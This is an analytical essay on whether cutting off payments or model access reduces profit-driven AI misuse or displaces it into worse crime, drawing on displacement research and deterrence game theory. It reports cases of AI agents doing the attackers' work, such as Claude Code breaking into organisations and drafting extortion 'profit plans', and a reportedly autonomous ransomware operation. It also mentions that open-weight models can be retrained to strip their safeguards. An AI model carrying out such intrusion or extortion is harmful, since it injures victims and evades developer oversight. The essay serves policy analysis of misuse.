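# Does Cutting Off the Money from AI Misuse Stop It or Make It Worse?

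## What is a profit channel, and how do people make money from misusing AI?

Many people who misuse artificial intelligence do it for money. They use AI models to write scam messages, break into company networks, imitate voices or produce fake sexual images, and they profit only if somebody pays them. Governments, banks and AI companies can try to block that payment or cut off access to the models. Whether this reduces harm depends on how the offenders respond.

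Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, to break into organisations, copy their files and threaten to publish them. Anthropic says the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The extortionist demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts.

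If such an extortionist loses the account or can no longer get victims to pay, they may give up crime. They may instead open an account with another company or download a model that no company can switch off. They may also sell the stolen files to other criminals or threaten the patients whose records are in them. A ban on paying ransoms succeeds if most extortionists give up, but it may do more damage than the ransoms did if most start threatening patients.

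### Payer, payment and cash-out

A profit channel is the way an offender turns an offence into money. It requires a payer, a payment method, and a way to cash out (turn the payment into something the offender can safely spend).

All three are easy to see in ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key. The attackers offer the key in exchange for a ransom. Victims who refuse usually have to restore their systems from backups or rebuild them from scratch. AI models can now do the attackers' work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) lists JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely by itself.

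*Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (Brammer, 2022) traces the money from the attack to the cash-out, drawing on interviews with police, insurers, banks and firms that analyse cryptocurrency transactions. A victim that holds no cryptocurrency has its bank send ordinary money to a cryptocurrency business or a firm that specialises in ransom payments. The business converts the money to cryptocurrency, which the victim or the firm sends to a wallet the attackers control. The attackers divide it among their associates. They then run the coins through exchanges with lax controls or through mixers, services that blend many users' funds to hide where each came from, because outsiders can trace most Bitcoin transfers. Finally, they swap the coins for ordinary currency or buy things that hold their value, such as gold or real estate. They spend part of the proceeds on new malware and staff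 for the next attack.

Only some of the businesses along this route are regulated. A government can order a bank or a licensed exchange to refuse a transfer, but it has much less control over a dark-net market.

Extortion is only one way to make money from misusing AI. Scammers deceive their victims. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes fraudsters who clone the voice of an executive or a relative and persuade people to transfer money. Sellers of fake sexual images have willing customers, and some sellers' customers are other criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking operator who ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. Anthropic suspects this operator of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money for not leaking it. Another attacker claimed to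 have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies as rewards for reporting security flaws, after breaking into both and extorting them.

One theft can bring in money from several payers. In the 2025 case, Claude Code drew up "profit plans" for the extortionist, and Anthropic published a reconstruction of one. It listed three sources of income: blackmailing the organisation, selling its data, and blackmailing its major donors one by one. A further option combined them, with data sales as the fallback. A law that stopped the organisation from paying would have removed one of the three sources.

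### Where the channel can be closed

Five kinds of measure come up repeatedly in debates about crime for profit, and they act at different points.

| Measure | What it closes | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ban: a law forbids some or all victims to pay a ransom | The payer | Secret payments, victims in other countries, buyers of stolen data |
| Refusal by a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for sellers | The means of payment | Other processors, vouchers, cryptocurrency |
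| Sanctions: a government forbids dealings with named people, groups or exchanges | Payment and cash-out, wherever businesses obey | Unregulated exchanges, groups that the victim cannot identify |
| Seizure of a marketplace by police | The place where criminal sellers meet buyers | Private sales, rival marketplaces |
| Account ban by an AI company | The tool | The entire profit channel, other AI models |

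*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) gives an example of closing the means of payment. Sellers of fake anti-virus software frightened people into paying $60 to $80 by credit card for a program that did nothing. In 2011 banks, police and security researchers froze the payments to these sellers. Police have also taken control of whole criminal forums to gather evidence.

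The account ban is the only measure in the table that doesn't target the money, but it can still make a crime unprofitable. Thomas and colleagues distinguish "profit centers", the schemes that bring in money from victims, from "support centers", the services that criminals buy from one another to run those schemes, such as access to hacked computers or people who solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots. A scheme collapses once its inputs cost more than it earns. An AI account is one such input, although Thomas and colleagues reserve "support center" for services with no credible lawful use, and AI models have many lawful uses.

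How much an account ban sets back an offender depends on whether they have a substitute, such as an open-weight model. Anybody can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Users can then run the model on their own machines without the developer's supervision, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit their requests and revoke their access, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which according to Bengio and colleagues hinders casual users, but a determined user can keep a copy or find one elsewhere.

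A surveillance case shows the limit of banning accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that a consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic assessed that the consultant worked with Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

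### Misuse that has no payer

A profit channel matters only to an offender who wants money. For example, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor who stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 to $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale. If neither the victim nor a buyer pays, the actor earns nothing from the theft.

Espionage does not depend on ransom payments, so banning them would not affect it. The same 2026 report describes an operator that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. The operator used AI to steal a software kit for a drone's vision system and mail from government and diplomatic bodies. This material is valuable for what a government can learn from it.

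States sometimes misuse AI to make money. Anthropic found North Korean workers who relied on Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences, so that their salaries could fund the country's weapons programmes. Employers pay these workers through the payroll, so a measure that stops the wages also cuts off money the state wants.

A third motive is ideology. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, a person who hacks for a political cause, used Claude against European parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist then published dark-web services where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Publishing this information caused harm without any customer paying for it. But political manipulation can also be a business. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, whose network took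 different political sides depending on who was paying. Stopping the fees would remove the agency's reason to continue, but its clients would still want the propaganda and might produce it themselves.

Some people misuse AI for status. Musicians and other public figures bought fake views and followers before AI could write convincing comments. Thomas and colleagues mention that in 2012 more than 2 billion views disappeared from YouTube music videos controlled by Sony and Universal. A performer who has an AI model write admiring comments under invented names is also seeking status. Payment processors can cut off a shop that sells fake popularity, but there is no payment to block when the performer runs the model at home.

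The gap is widest with sexual gratification. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. No one pays a person who makes these images for private use, so financial measures can reach only those who sell them. People can also make fake nude images of acquaintances without a buyer. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) reports that a pupil at Lancaster Country Day School used generative AI to make such images of more than 50 classmates.

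Cutting off payments can stop only some blackmail. Bengio and colleagues note that blackmailers who use AI-generated content demand money, secrets or nude images. Banks can block the payments, but not the secrets or images that victims send.

### Quitting, moving and escalating

Offenders who lose their profit channel may quit, meaning that they stop offending. If they carry on in some other way, criminologists speak of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* defines it as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another because of an attempt at prevention. For an extortionist who uses AI, the five forms could look like this:

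- Place: the extortionist attacks organisations in a country that has no payment ban.
- Time: they wait until the police have moved on to something else.
- Target: they leave hospitals alone and go after law firms.
- Method, or tactical displacement: they commit the same crime differently. They might replace a banned account with an open-weight model, or stop encrypting files and only threaten to publish them, which is known as data-only extortion.
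- Type of crime, or offence displacement: they drop extortion and use the same skills for bank fraud.

Hamilton-Smith includes a sixth form, perpetrator displacement, in which a new offender takes the place of one who has gone. The Center prefers to call this replacement, because it uses "displacement" for something an offender does to keep offending. The distinction is useful for AI because a ban can make one extortionist quit for good and still leave the number of attacks unchanged, if newcomers take over. Newcomers can do this more easily when an AI model supplies the skill they used to lack.

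Displacement can leave the public better off, as when a robber turns to petty theft. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls such shifts "benign" and uses "malign" for any shift that makes matters worse, whether through more crimes, more serious ones or more vulnerable victims. Escalation is narrower than malign displacement, because it covers only shifts to conduct that does more harm per incident than the conduct that was blocked. An extortionist who moves from a clinic's management to its psychiatric patients has changed target and may well have escalated too. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" when they study whether offenders have a reason to stay with the milder crime.

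A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places, targets or offences it was aimed at, which is called diffusion of benefits. For example, a project against commercial burglary might reduce shoplifting too. Cutting off money could have a similar effect. If police close an exchange because ransomware gangs cash out there, people who sell stolen card records and use the same exchange also lose their way to cash out.

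When critics warn that closing a profit channel will make offenders "more destructive", they may mean that each incident will do more harm or that there will be more incidents. For example, an extortionist who used to live on a few large ransoms might need hundreds of small frauds to earn as much. The two have to be weighed together, so CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* recommends comparing the harm an intervention causes with the harm it prevents. The Center gives an example in which a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 new ones appear in another, a net gain of 50. This assumes that all the crimes are equally serious. If each new crime does twice the harm of an old one, there is no gain, and if it does three times the harm, the measure has added harm equal to 50 of the original crimes.

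The third meaning concerns how far a harm can be undone, which incident counts don't measure. A bank may refund a fraudulent card payment, and a company with good backups can restore encrypted files. Nobody can take back medical records or intimate images once strangers have copied them. A shift from encryption to data-only extortion is therefore hard to judge. A hospital whose computers keep running can go on treating patients, which may save lives that week, but the people whose files are leaked remain exposed permanently.

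## When would an offender quit, move or turn to something worse?

Economists often treat an offender like anyone else choosing a job. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) describes a professional criminal who estimates a crime's proceeds and costs, then compares the net return with those from other crimes and lawful work. One cost is punishment, which Stigler approximates by multiplying the punishment by the chance of receiving it, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts as $100.

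An offender who has just lost a profit channel also has to pay for the move to another one. For example, a ransomware attacker who takes up bank fraud needs new contacts, new tools and some practice. Each option is therefore worth:

value = reward − expected penalty − cost of switching

The offender picks the option with the highest value. Quitting is one option, and its reward is whatever the offender can earn lawfully.

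Suppose an extortionist has broken into a clinic's network. The table gives invented figures, in thousands of dollars a year, for five things they could do. The clinic and its patients would both pay in cryptocurrency, which the extortionist can cash out at only one exchange.

| Option | Reward − penalty − switching | Value at first | Value if the clinic cannot pay | Value if the exchange closes |
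|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the clinic's files | 100 − 10 − 0 | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Disable the clinic's medical devices | 120 − 60 − 0 | 60 | −60 | −60 |
| Threaten to publish patients' records unless they pay | 60 − 30 − 5 | 25 | 25 | −35 |
| Commit bank fraud | 40 − 15 − 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Take a lawful job | 22 − 0 − 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At first, the extortionist does best by encrypting the files. If a law stops the clinic from paying, threatening the patients becomes the best option. That threat is no more profitable than before, but the law doesn't affect it because the patients pay with their own money. Disabling the medical devices would do even more harm, but it is no longer profitable because the clinic would have paid that ransom too. If the police close the exchange instead, the extortionist can't cash out money from the clinic or the patients, and takes the job.

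Closing a payment channel pushes an offender to a worse crime only if that crime has a separate source of reward and the reward makes it more attractive than quitting. If the milder and the worse crime depend on the same payer, cutting off that payer makes both less rewarding.

This assumes that the clinic can't pay under any circumstances. But the law might exempt life-threatening emergencies, or the clinic's managers might break the law to save a patient but not to save their files. Encrypting the files would then earn nothing, while disabling the devices would still be worth 60. A partial ban can therefore leave attacks that endanger patients profitable, when a complete ban would make them worthless.

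Selling stolen data is a common independent source of reward. Li and Liao (2021) modelled ransomware attackers who sell the data they steal, and concluded that keeping backups and refusing to pay no longer work as defences. But victims who suspect that attackers will sell their data anyway may be less willing to pay, so selling data does not always raise profits.

### Marginal deterrence

Doubling a fine doubles the expected penalty and costs the state little. But Stigler argued against punishing every crime as severely as possible, because offenders also choose how serious a crime to commit. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, an attacker would face no greater penalty for killing the victim.

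Stigler argued that preserving marginal deterrence (the incentive to stop at the milder crime) requires expected penalties to rise with the gains from crime, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net profit. Mookherjee and Png worked out the best penalties when people can choose among more and less harmful acts in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994). They found that penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

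Stigler wrote about penalties, but an offender who weighs rewards against penalties will respond to a change in either. In the clinic example, the extortionist originally made $65,000 more by encrypting the files than by threatening patients. The payment ban removed that reason to leave the patients alone. The authorities could discourage the switch by adding $6,000 to the expected penalties for threatening patients, which would make the lawful job more attractive than the threats.

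Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, looked for the effect among 7,963 inmates of US prisons. They graded each inmate's crime on a 43-level federal scale, where marijuana trafficking is level 13 and first-degree murder is level 43. Where sentences rose more steeply with the severity of the crime, inmates had on average committed less severe crimes. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for the clinic case, because the sample includes only people who went to prison, leaves out life and death sentences, and concerns penalties, not rewards. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, studied kidnapping and murder in Italy, a milder and a worse crime that can have the same victim.

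### Selten's kidnapping game

Extortion victims pay only if they believe the offender will carry out the threat, but carrying it out often brings the offender nothing.

Selten's *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (1976) models this problem as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if so, how much to demand. The family makes an offer, which may be lower. The kidnapper then kills the hostage or releases them for that sum, and the police may catch the kidnapper.

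Game theorists solve such a game backwards from the last decision. A kidnapper who kills the hostage gets no money and risks a heavier punishment, so one who thinks only of their own interest will release the hostage for any offer, however small. The family can work this out, so it offers next to nothing, and the kidnapping isn't worth the trouble. This is called the commitment problem, because the kidnapper would profit from committing to the threat but has no way to do so. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches the same result for threats in general. Threateners cannot extract money with a threat if carrying it out would leave them worse off and they cannot commit to it.

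Selten's kidnapper can make money only because they might act against their own interest. If the family offers less than the demand, there is some chance that the kidnapper will kill the hostage anyway, perhaps in anger. Selten assumed that this chance grows as the offer falls short:

chance of killing = a × (1 − offer ÷ demand)

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1. It is the chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage if the family offers nothing.

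Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, applied the game to ransomware, with encrypted files in place of the hostage. Suppose a company would lose $900,000 if the attacker destroyed its files, *a* is 0.5, and the police have almost no chance of catching the attacker. The company does best to pay any demand up to $300,000 in full. If the attacker demands $600,000, the company does best to offer $150,000 and accept a 37.5% risk of losing the files. If the demand exceeds $900,000, it offers nothing. The attacker earns most by demanding $300,000, the largest sum that the company will pay without haggling. In general the best demand is:

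demand = [a ÷ (1 + a)] × [loss ÷ (1 − chance of capture)]

If *a* is zero, the best demand is zero. The same is true if the company has perfect backups and has nothing to lose.

If a law forces the company to offer nothing, the chance that an attacker who has already encrypted the files will destroy them rises to its maximum, *a*, here 50%. But an attacker who expects an offer of zero has no reason to attack. The law puts current victims in more danger and reduces the number of future ones. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2015), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, describe the same trade-off: limiting what families can pay makes kidnappings rarer, but it may also affect how many hostages die and how long the others remain captive.

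Selten assumed that the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether the hostage lives or dies. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, dropped this assumption. Releasing the hostage remains the kidnapper's better choice if killing makes capture more likely. But killing may become the better choice if releasing the hostage makes capture more likely, for instance because the hostage can identify the kidnapper. In this model, marginal deterrence depends on the chance of being caught in each case as well as on the sentence.

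### Reputation

Selten's kidnapper plays only once and never gains by killing. But Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2007) showed that a long-lived extorter, such as a gang that expects many victims, can make credible threats because it gains from a reputation for carrying out punishments. If a victim refuses, the gang may publish the files or kill the hostage, even though this hurts the gang somewhat, so that the next victim believes the threat.

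Victims who expect to lose their files whether or not they pay will keep their money, so Cartwright and colleagues conclude that a ransomware gang does best to be tough on those who refuse and fair to those who pay. They add that a reputation for this is hard to build, because a victim who complains on a web forum may say only that the files are gone, without explaining how the bargaining went.

A gang's reputation is worth something only if somebody will pay in the future. If nobody could ever pay again, the gang would gain nothing by making an example of a victim. It has much more reason to do so if a ban covers only one of the countries where it works, or if it thinks a few disasters would make the government give in. The government has a commitment problem too, because it may announce that it will never negotiate and then face a hostage it could save by paying. Lapan and Sandler (1988),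 in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, studied when a government would want to bind itself in advance for this reason.

### Why the average attack may get worse

Harm per attack could rise after a payment ban because offenders put more pressure on their existing victims, because they move to a worse crime, or because the milder offenders quit. A government that confuses these explanations may wrongly repeal or keep the ban.

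Greater pressure on a current victim can be temporary. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) models a kidnapper who decides each day whether to accept the family's offer, hold the hostage another day, or end the kidnapping without a ransom. Waiting costs money and gives the police more time, but the family may find more to pay. In the model, kidnappers hold hostages longer when the first offer is low and when offers rise quickly. A measure that only delays payment could therefore prolong captivity, while one that makes payment impossible removes the kidnapper's reason to wait.

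A switch to a different kind of crime lasts longer. An extortionist who gives up on clinics and starts threatening patients has learned a new way to extort people, and may keep using it after the original case is over. Critics of payment bans have most reason to fear this kind of escalation, which requires the independent source of reward described above.

The selection effect is a rise in average severity that happens because milder offenders quit. Suppose 100 offenders commit one crime each. Eighty do 1 unit of harm each and twenty do 5 units each, for a total of 180 units, or 1.8 per crime. After a payment ban, sixty of the milder offenders quit. The remaining forty do 120 units of harm, or 3 per crime. The average crime is now two-thirds more harmful, although total harm has fallen by a third and the remaining offenders haven't changed their behaviour.

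A general fall in profits might well drive out the mildest offenders first, because in the model by Mookherjee and Png, people who gain more from crime choose acts at least as severe as those chosen by people who gain less. But if a measure affects only the largest ransoms, the most dangerous gangs may lose the most and leave first, which would lower average severity. A rise in the average ransom demand could occur because milder offenders left or because those who stayed demanded more. Researchers can tell which happened only if they follow the same offenders before and after the measure.

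### The break-even rule

If some offenders quit and others escalate, a simple sum shows whether total harm goes up or down. Start with a group of offenders who each do one unit of harm. After the measure:

- a share *q* quits and does no harm;
- a share *e* escalates, and each of these offenders does *k* units of harm, where *k* is the harm ratio (the harm of one escalated incident divided by the harm of an original one);
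- everyone else, a share of 1 − q − e, carries on or moves to something equally harmful.

The total harm per original offender is now:

(1 − q − e) + ek = 1 − q + e(k − 1)

It was 1 before the measure, so harm falls if:

q > e(k − 1)

The left side is the harm that disappears because people quit. The right side is the extra harm from those who escalate.

Suppose 30% of offenders quit and 5% escalate, and each escalated incident is *k* times as harmful as an original one. Total harm falls if 0.30 is greater than 0.05 × (*k* − 1), which means *k* has to be below 7. If *k* is 3, total harm falls by 20%. If *k* is 10, it rises by 15%. This limit is sensitive to the share that escalates. If 10% escalated instead of 5%, *k* would have to be below 4.

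The rule covers only people who already offend. A measure that makes a crime unprofitable may also discourage newcomers, and this benefit could be large. Detotto and colleagues cite an estimate that each concession to kidnappers leads to two or three more abductions, but it comes from research on terrorist hostage-taking and may not apply to online extortion. The measure can also have less effect if newcomers replace the people who quit.

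The rule also assumes that offenders who continue do so at the same rate as before. Suppose that 30% quit and 5% escalate with a harm ratio of 3, but the other 65% carry out 50% more attacks to make up for lost income. Total harm then rises by 12.5% instead of falling by 20%. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model (*Extortion*, 1998), gangs may become more active when police protection increases. But Stigler pointed out that the chance of at least one conviction rises with every offence. If each fraud carries a 1% risk of conviction, someone who commits a hundred frauds has a 63% chance of being convicted at least once.

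The harm ratio is the hardest number to estimate, because temporary and permanent harms are hard to compare. A few extreme cases can also decide the result. If nine out of ten escalated incidents are twice as harmful as the original crime and the tenth is 60 times as harmful, the average *k* is 7.8. In the example where 30% quit and 5% escalate, total harm would rise because this average is above the limit of 7, even though nine of the ten incidents are far below it. Anybody who uses the rule to judge a measure should therefore try a range of values for *k*.

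### Do offenders really calculate like this?

Many offenders know little about the penalties they face, and some act out of anger or habit. Scholars have long disagreed about how far calculation explains even ransom kidnapping, which looks like a business. An earlier study by Marongiu and Clarke, mentioned by Detotto and colleagues, contrasted two explanations for Sardinia's many kidnappings: a "subculture of violence" and limited rational choice. Under the second, offenders need only roughly compare the few options they know about. For example, an extortionist can notice that clinics have stopped paying without working out the value of every crime.

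Cartwright and colleagues defend game theory with two further points. Rational choice leaves room for emotions such as anger and panic, and Selten's game depends on them. Ransomware criminals also earn more the closer they come to the best strategy, so they are likely to approach it by trial and error even if they never calculate it. The second argument is convincing for a gang that attacks hundreds of companies and sees within days which ones pay. It is much weaker for someone who commits a single crime, or who faces a new law and has no experience of how victims will respond to it. Such a person may escalate even when it doesn't pay, or quit when escalating would have been profitable.

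These doubts affect predictions of how many people will quit or escalate, but not the break-even rule, which applies equally whether an extortionist quits after careful thought or out of boredom.

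## How often does crime move when it is blocked?

Criminologists have spent decades studying whether burglary, street drug dealing and other ordinary crimes move when somebody blocks them. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), one of the most comprehensive reviews, covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Such prevention uses measures like locks, alarms, cameras and street closures to make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, without trying to change the offender's character. Stopping ransom payments similarly removes the reward.

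The 102 evaluations contained 574 observations, each a check for one kind of movement. For example, an evaluation of new door locks would contain three observations if it checked whether burglars moved to the next housing estate, whether they started breaking in through windows, and whether car theft rose. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

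Two reviewers independently judged whether the evidence in each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*. This standard is easy to meet, since a rise in car theft after the locks went in is consistent with displacement but may have had another cause. The Center warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident answer.

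The 26% figure is the share of checks that found displacement, not a share of crimes or offenders, so it doesn't mean that 26% of blocked crimes happened somewhere else. It also can't replace *e* in the break-even rule, because *e* is the share of offenders who escalate, and displacement includes moves to milder crimes.

Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved to another place with the crime that the measure prevented. In those 13, the measures prevented more crime on average than they moved, so they still reduced crime.

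### Moving to a new place or a new crime

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the observations by type. The last row below combines all the types except spatial.

| Type of movement | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place (spatial) | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime (offence) | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
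| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method (tactical) | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All except place | 300 | 84 (28%) | 52 (17%) |

Displacement is more common than diffusion for every type except place, where diffusion is more common. Nearly half the observations concern place, so the two are about equally common overall.

Closing a profit channel mostly risks causing these other types of displacement. After a payment ban, an extortionist could attack organisations abroad, threaten patients, switch to data-only extortion or commit bank fraud. Only the first is a change of place, and the rest belong in other rows of the table. The last row is therefore a better guide to payment bans than the overall figures.

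It is still a rough guide, because the rates for method and time are each based on only 11 cases of displacement, and one evaluation could contribute several observations. Researchers may also have checked whether offenders switched to another type of crime mainly where they already suspected it, which would raise the rate for that kind of displacement.

However, an evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British community development programme, found that other types of crime fell along with the original one more often than they rose in its place. The Center reports that they fell with it in 21% to 25% of the 383 zones studied around the programme's neighbourhoods, and replaced it in at most 5%.

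Two of the Center's examples resemble closing a profit channel. Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, and cheque fraud fell sharply. Researchers checked a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up and found no evidence of a shift. In the early 1990s, New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines. Crime at the machines fell, with no sign that offenders had turned to bank robbery or other kinds of robbery. Robbing a bank takes more planning than robbing somebody who has just withdrawn cash, and the penalty is usually heavier, so offenders may not have considered it worthwhile.

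A later review by CREST describes a less encouraging case, in which thefts of vehicles and bicycles, thefts from people, and robberies all rose after households installed anti-burglary devices. Robbers use force or threats, so part of this shift may have been an escalation. CREST also describes the port of Rotterdam, where new security measures made it harder for outsiders to smuggle cocaine. The cocaine was still worth a great deal to anyone who could get it out of the port, and port employees then began helping traffickers get past the checks or giving them access cards.

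### Later reviews

*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) examined whether crime moves when police concentrate on a small area, for example through extra patrols or a crackdown. It found 44 eligible studies, but 25 had no control area and so couldn't separate the effect of the policing from a general rise or fall in crime.

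Sixteen studies had enough data for a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies. For each study, Bowers and colleagues calculated an odds ratio by dividing the number of crimes before the policing by the number after it, then dividing the result by the same fraction for a control area. A ratio above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area. Some studies had several possible figures, so the team calculated a best case and a worst case.

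In the best case, the average ratio was 1.39 where the police intervened and 1.14 in the surrounding areas. In the worst case, the ratios were 1.15 and 1.04, and 1.04 is too close to 1 to distinguish from no change. Crime fell in the policed areas without a detectable rise around them. The five studies that assigned areas at random, which give the strongest evidence, averaged 1.34 in the policed areas and 1.15 around them.

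Studies of small areas might mislead if offenders travel further than researchers look, so *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covers measures in medium-sized and large areas. In its meta-analysis of 20 studies, crime fell significantly on average, with no significant displacement or diffusion. Carvalho and Guerra (2025) report in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* that another 2014 review, by Johnson, Guerette and Bowers, concluded that diffusion occurs at least as often as displacement.

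CREST's review of studies published up to March 2021 found some displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that tested for it (55%) and diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). The 55% is consistent with the 26% from Guerette and Bowers because CREST counted whole studies instead of single checks. A study that checked for ten kinds of movement and found one would count as a study with displacement. The 91% may be too high if researchers mainly looked for diffusion where they expected it. Of the 38 studies with displacement, 28 found a change of place, and only two found a change in the type of crime.

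Recent research on policing also gives mixed results. Carvalho and Guerra studied 3,423 police roadblocks in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza in 2012 and 2013. Violent crime fell by 35% around an average roadblock. It rose by 6% immediately after the police left, then dropped below its usual level for the next two or three days, which cancelled out the rise. The researchers found no displacement of crime to blocks within 1.5 kilometres.

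Carvalho and Guerra contrast this with an eight-month experiment on 1,919 street segments in Bogotá. The extra patrols barely reduced crime where they took place, yet an estimated 872 crimes moved to nearby streets. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reanalyses a policing experiment whose original evaluation had found no significant displacement of violent crime. A new statistical test gave fairly weak evidence that violent crime moved by up to 125 metres. Homicides and sexual assaults seemed to move further, but that result disappeared after a correction for the number of tests.

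### How much of the gain is lost?

A count of studies can't tell a government whether the crime that moved outweighs the crime that stopped. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to compare the two. It uses crime counts from three areas. A is the target area, B is a buffer zone where displaced crime would probably go, and C is a control area that the measure doesn't affect. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, gives the formula, in which 0 stands for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it:

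WDQ = (B₁ ÷ C₁ − B₀ ÷ C₀) ÷ (A₁ ÷ C₁ − A₀ ÷ C₀)

The first bracket is the change in the buffer zone, and the second is the change in the target area. Both are relative to the control area, so that a city-wide trend doesn't look like an effect of the measure.

Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 120 in the target area and rise from 100 to 120 in the buffer zone, while the control area stays at 1,000. The quotient is:

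(0.12 − 0.10) ÷ (0.12 − 0.20) = −0.25

A negative value means crime was displaced. Here the target area had 80 fewer burglaries and the buffer zone had 20 more, so displacement offset a quarter of the gain. At −1 displacement cancels the whole gain, and below −1 the measure has increased crime overall. A positive value means crime fell in the buffer zone too.

Changes in the control area can completely change the result. Suppose its burglaries fell from 1,000 to 800, with the other counts the same as in the example above. Without the measure, burglaries would presumably also have fallen by a fifth in the target area, to 160, and in the buffer zone, to 80. The measure therefore prevented only 40 burglaries in the target area and added 40 in the buffer zone, which makes the quotient −1.

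The formula can also mislead if the measure fails. If crime rises in both the target area and the buffer zone, both brackets are positive, so the quotient is positive too, which looks like diffusion. Bowers and Johnson therefore attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the target area.

Cahill applied the quotient to the redevelopment of five public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. She compared rings of up to 1,000 and 2,000 feet around the sites over several periods. The Washington results consistently indicated diffusion, while the Milwaukee results indicated displacement for some combinations of ring and period but not others. Cahill treats the quotient as a description, not as proof that the redevelopment caused the change.

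The quotient does not include the harm ratio. At a quotient of −0.25, total harm still rises if each new crime does more than four times the harm of an old one.

The formula would be harder to apply to a payment ban. The buffer would have to be other crimes, such as bank fraud or threats against patients, instead of other streets, and many victims never report those crimes. A national ban would also leave no unaffected victims in the country to serve as a control group.

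### What crime counts miss

EUCPN (2022), a European crime prevention network, uses pickpockets to explain why displacement is hard to detect. After a campaign against pickpocketing, thieves may start distracting their victims instead of stealing unnoticed, or they may switch to shoplifting. The new thefts may also fall outside the district the police are watching. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that offenders may move to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud, so published displacement rates may be too low.

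There is also an opposite bias. In 52% of the policing studies that Bowers and colleagues reviewed, it is unknown whether benefits spread, mostly because nobody checked. Whether crime was displaced is unknown in only 7%.

Crime counts also can't show whether the same people committed the new crimes, and few studies follow individual offenders. After a crackdown on street prostitution in London, researchers found that many of the women had quit prostitution altogether because it was no longer an easy way to make money.

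For *Cyber Prevent* (2026), the National Crime Agency searched police records for 1,041 people who had come to the attention of British police over cybercrime and been referred to its prevention programme between 2017 and 2025. Most were under 18. The search found that 144 had a later proven offence. Six of them had one under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, and the other 138 had only other kinds of offence.

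These 138 people may not have switched from hacking to other crimes. Some may have committed both all along, and the police may be less likely to detect hacking than an assault. The study had no comparison group, and the programme tried to steer young people towards lawful uses of their skills rather than close a profit channel. Among the 15 participants with an earlier offence of fraud by false representation, 40% reoffended, compared with 13% of the others. The group is very small, but this fits the programme staff's view that people who hack for money need a different kind of intervention.

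### Do online offenders move more easily?

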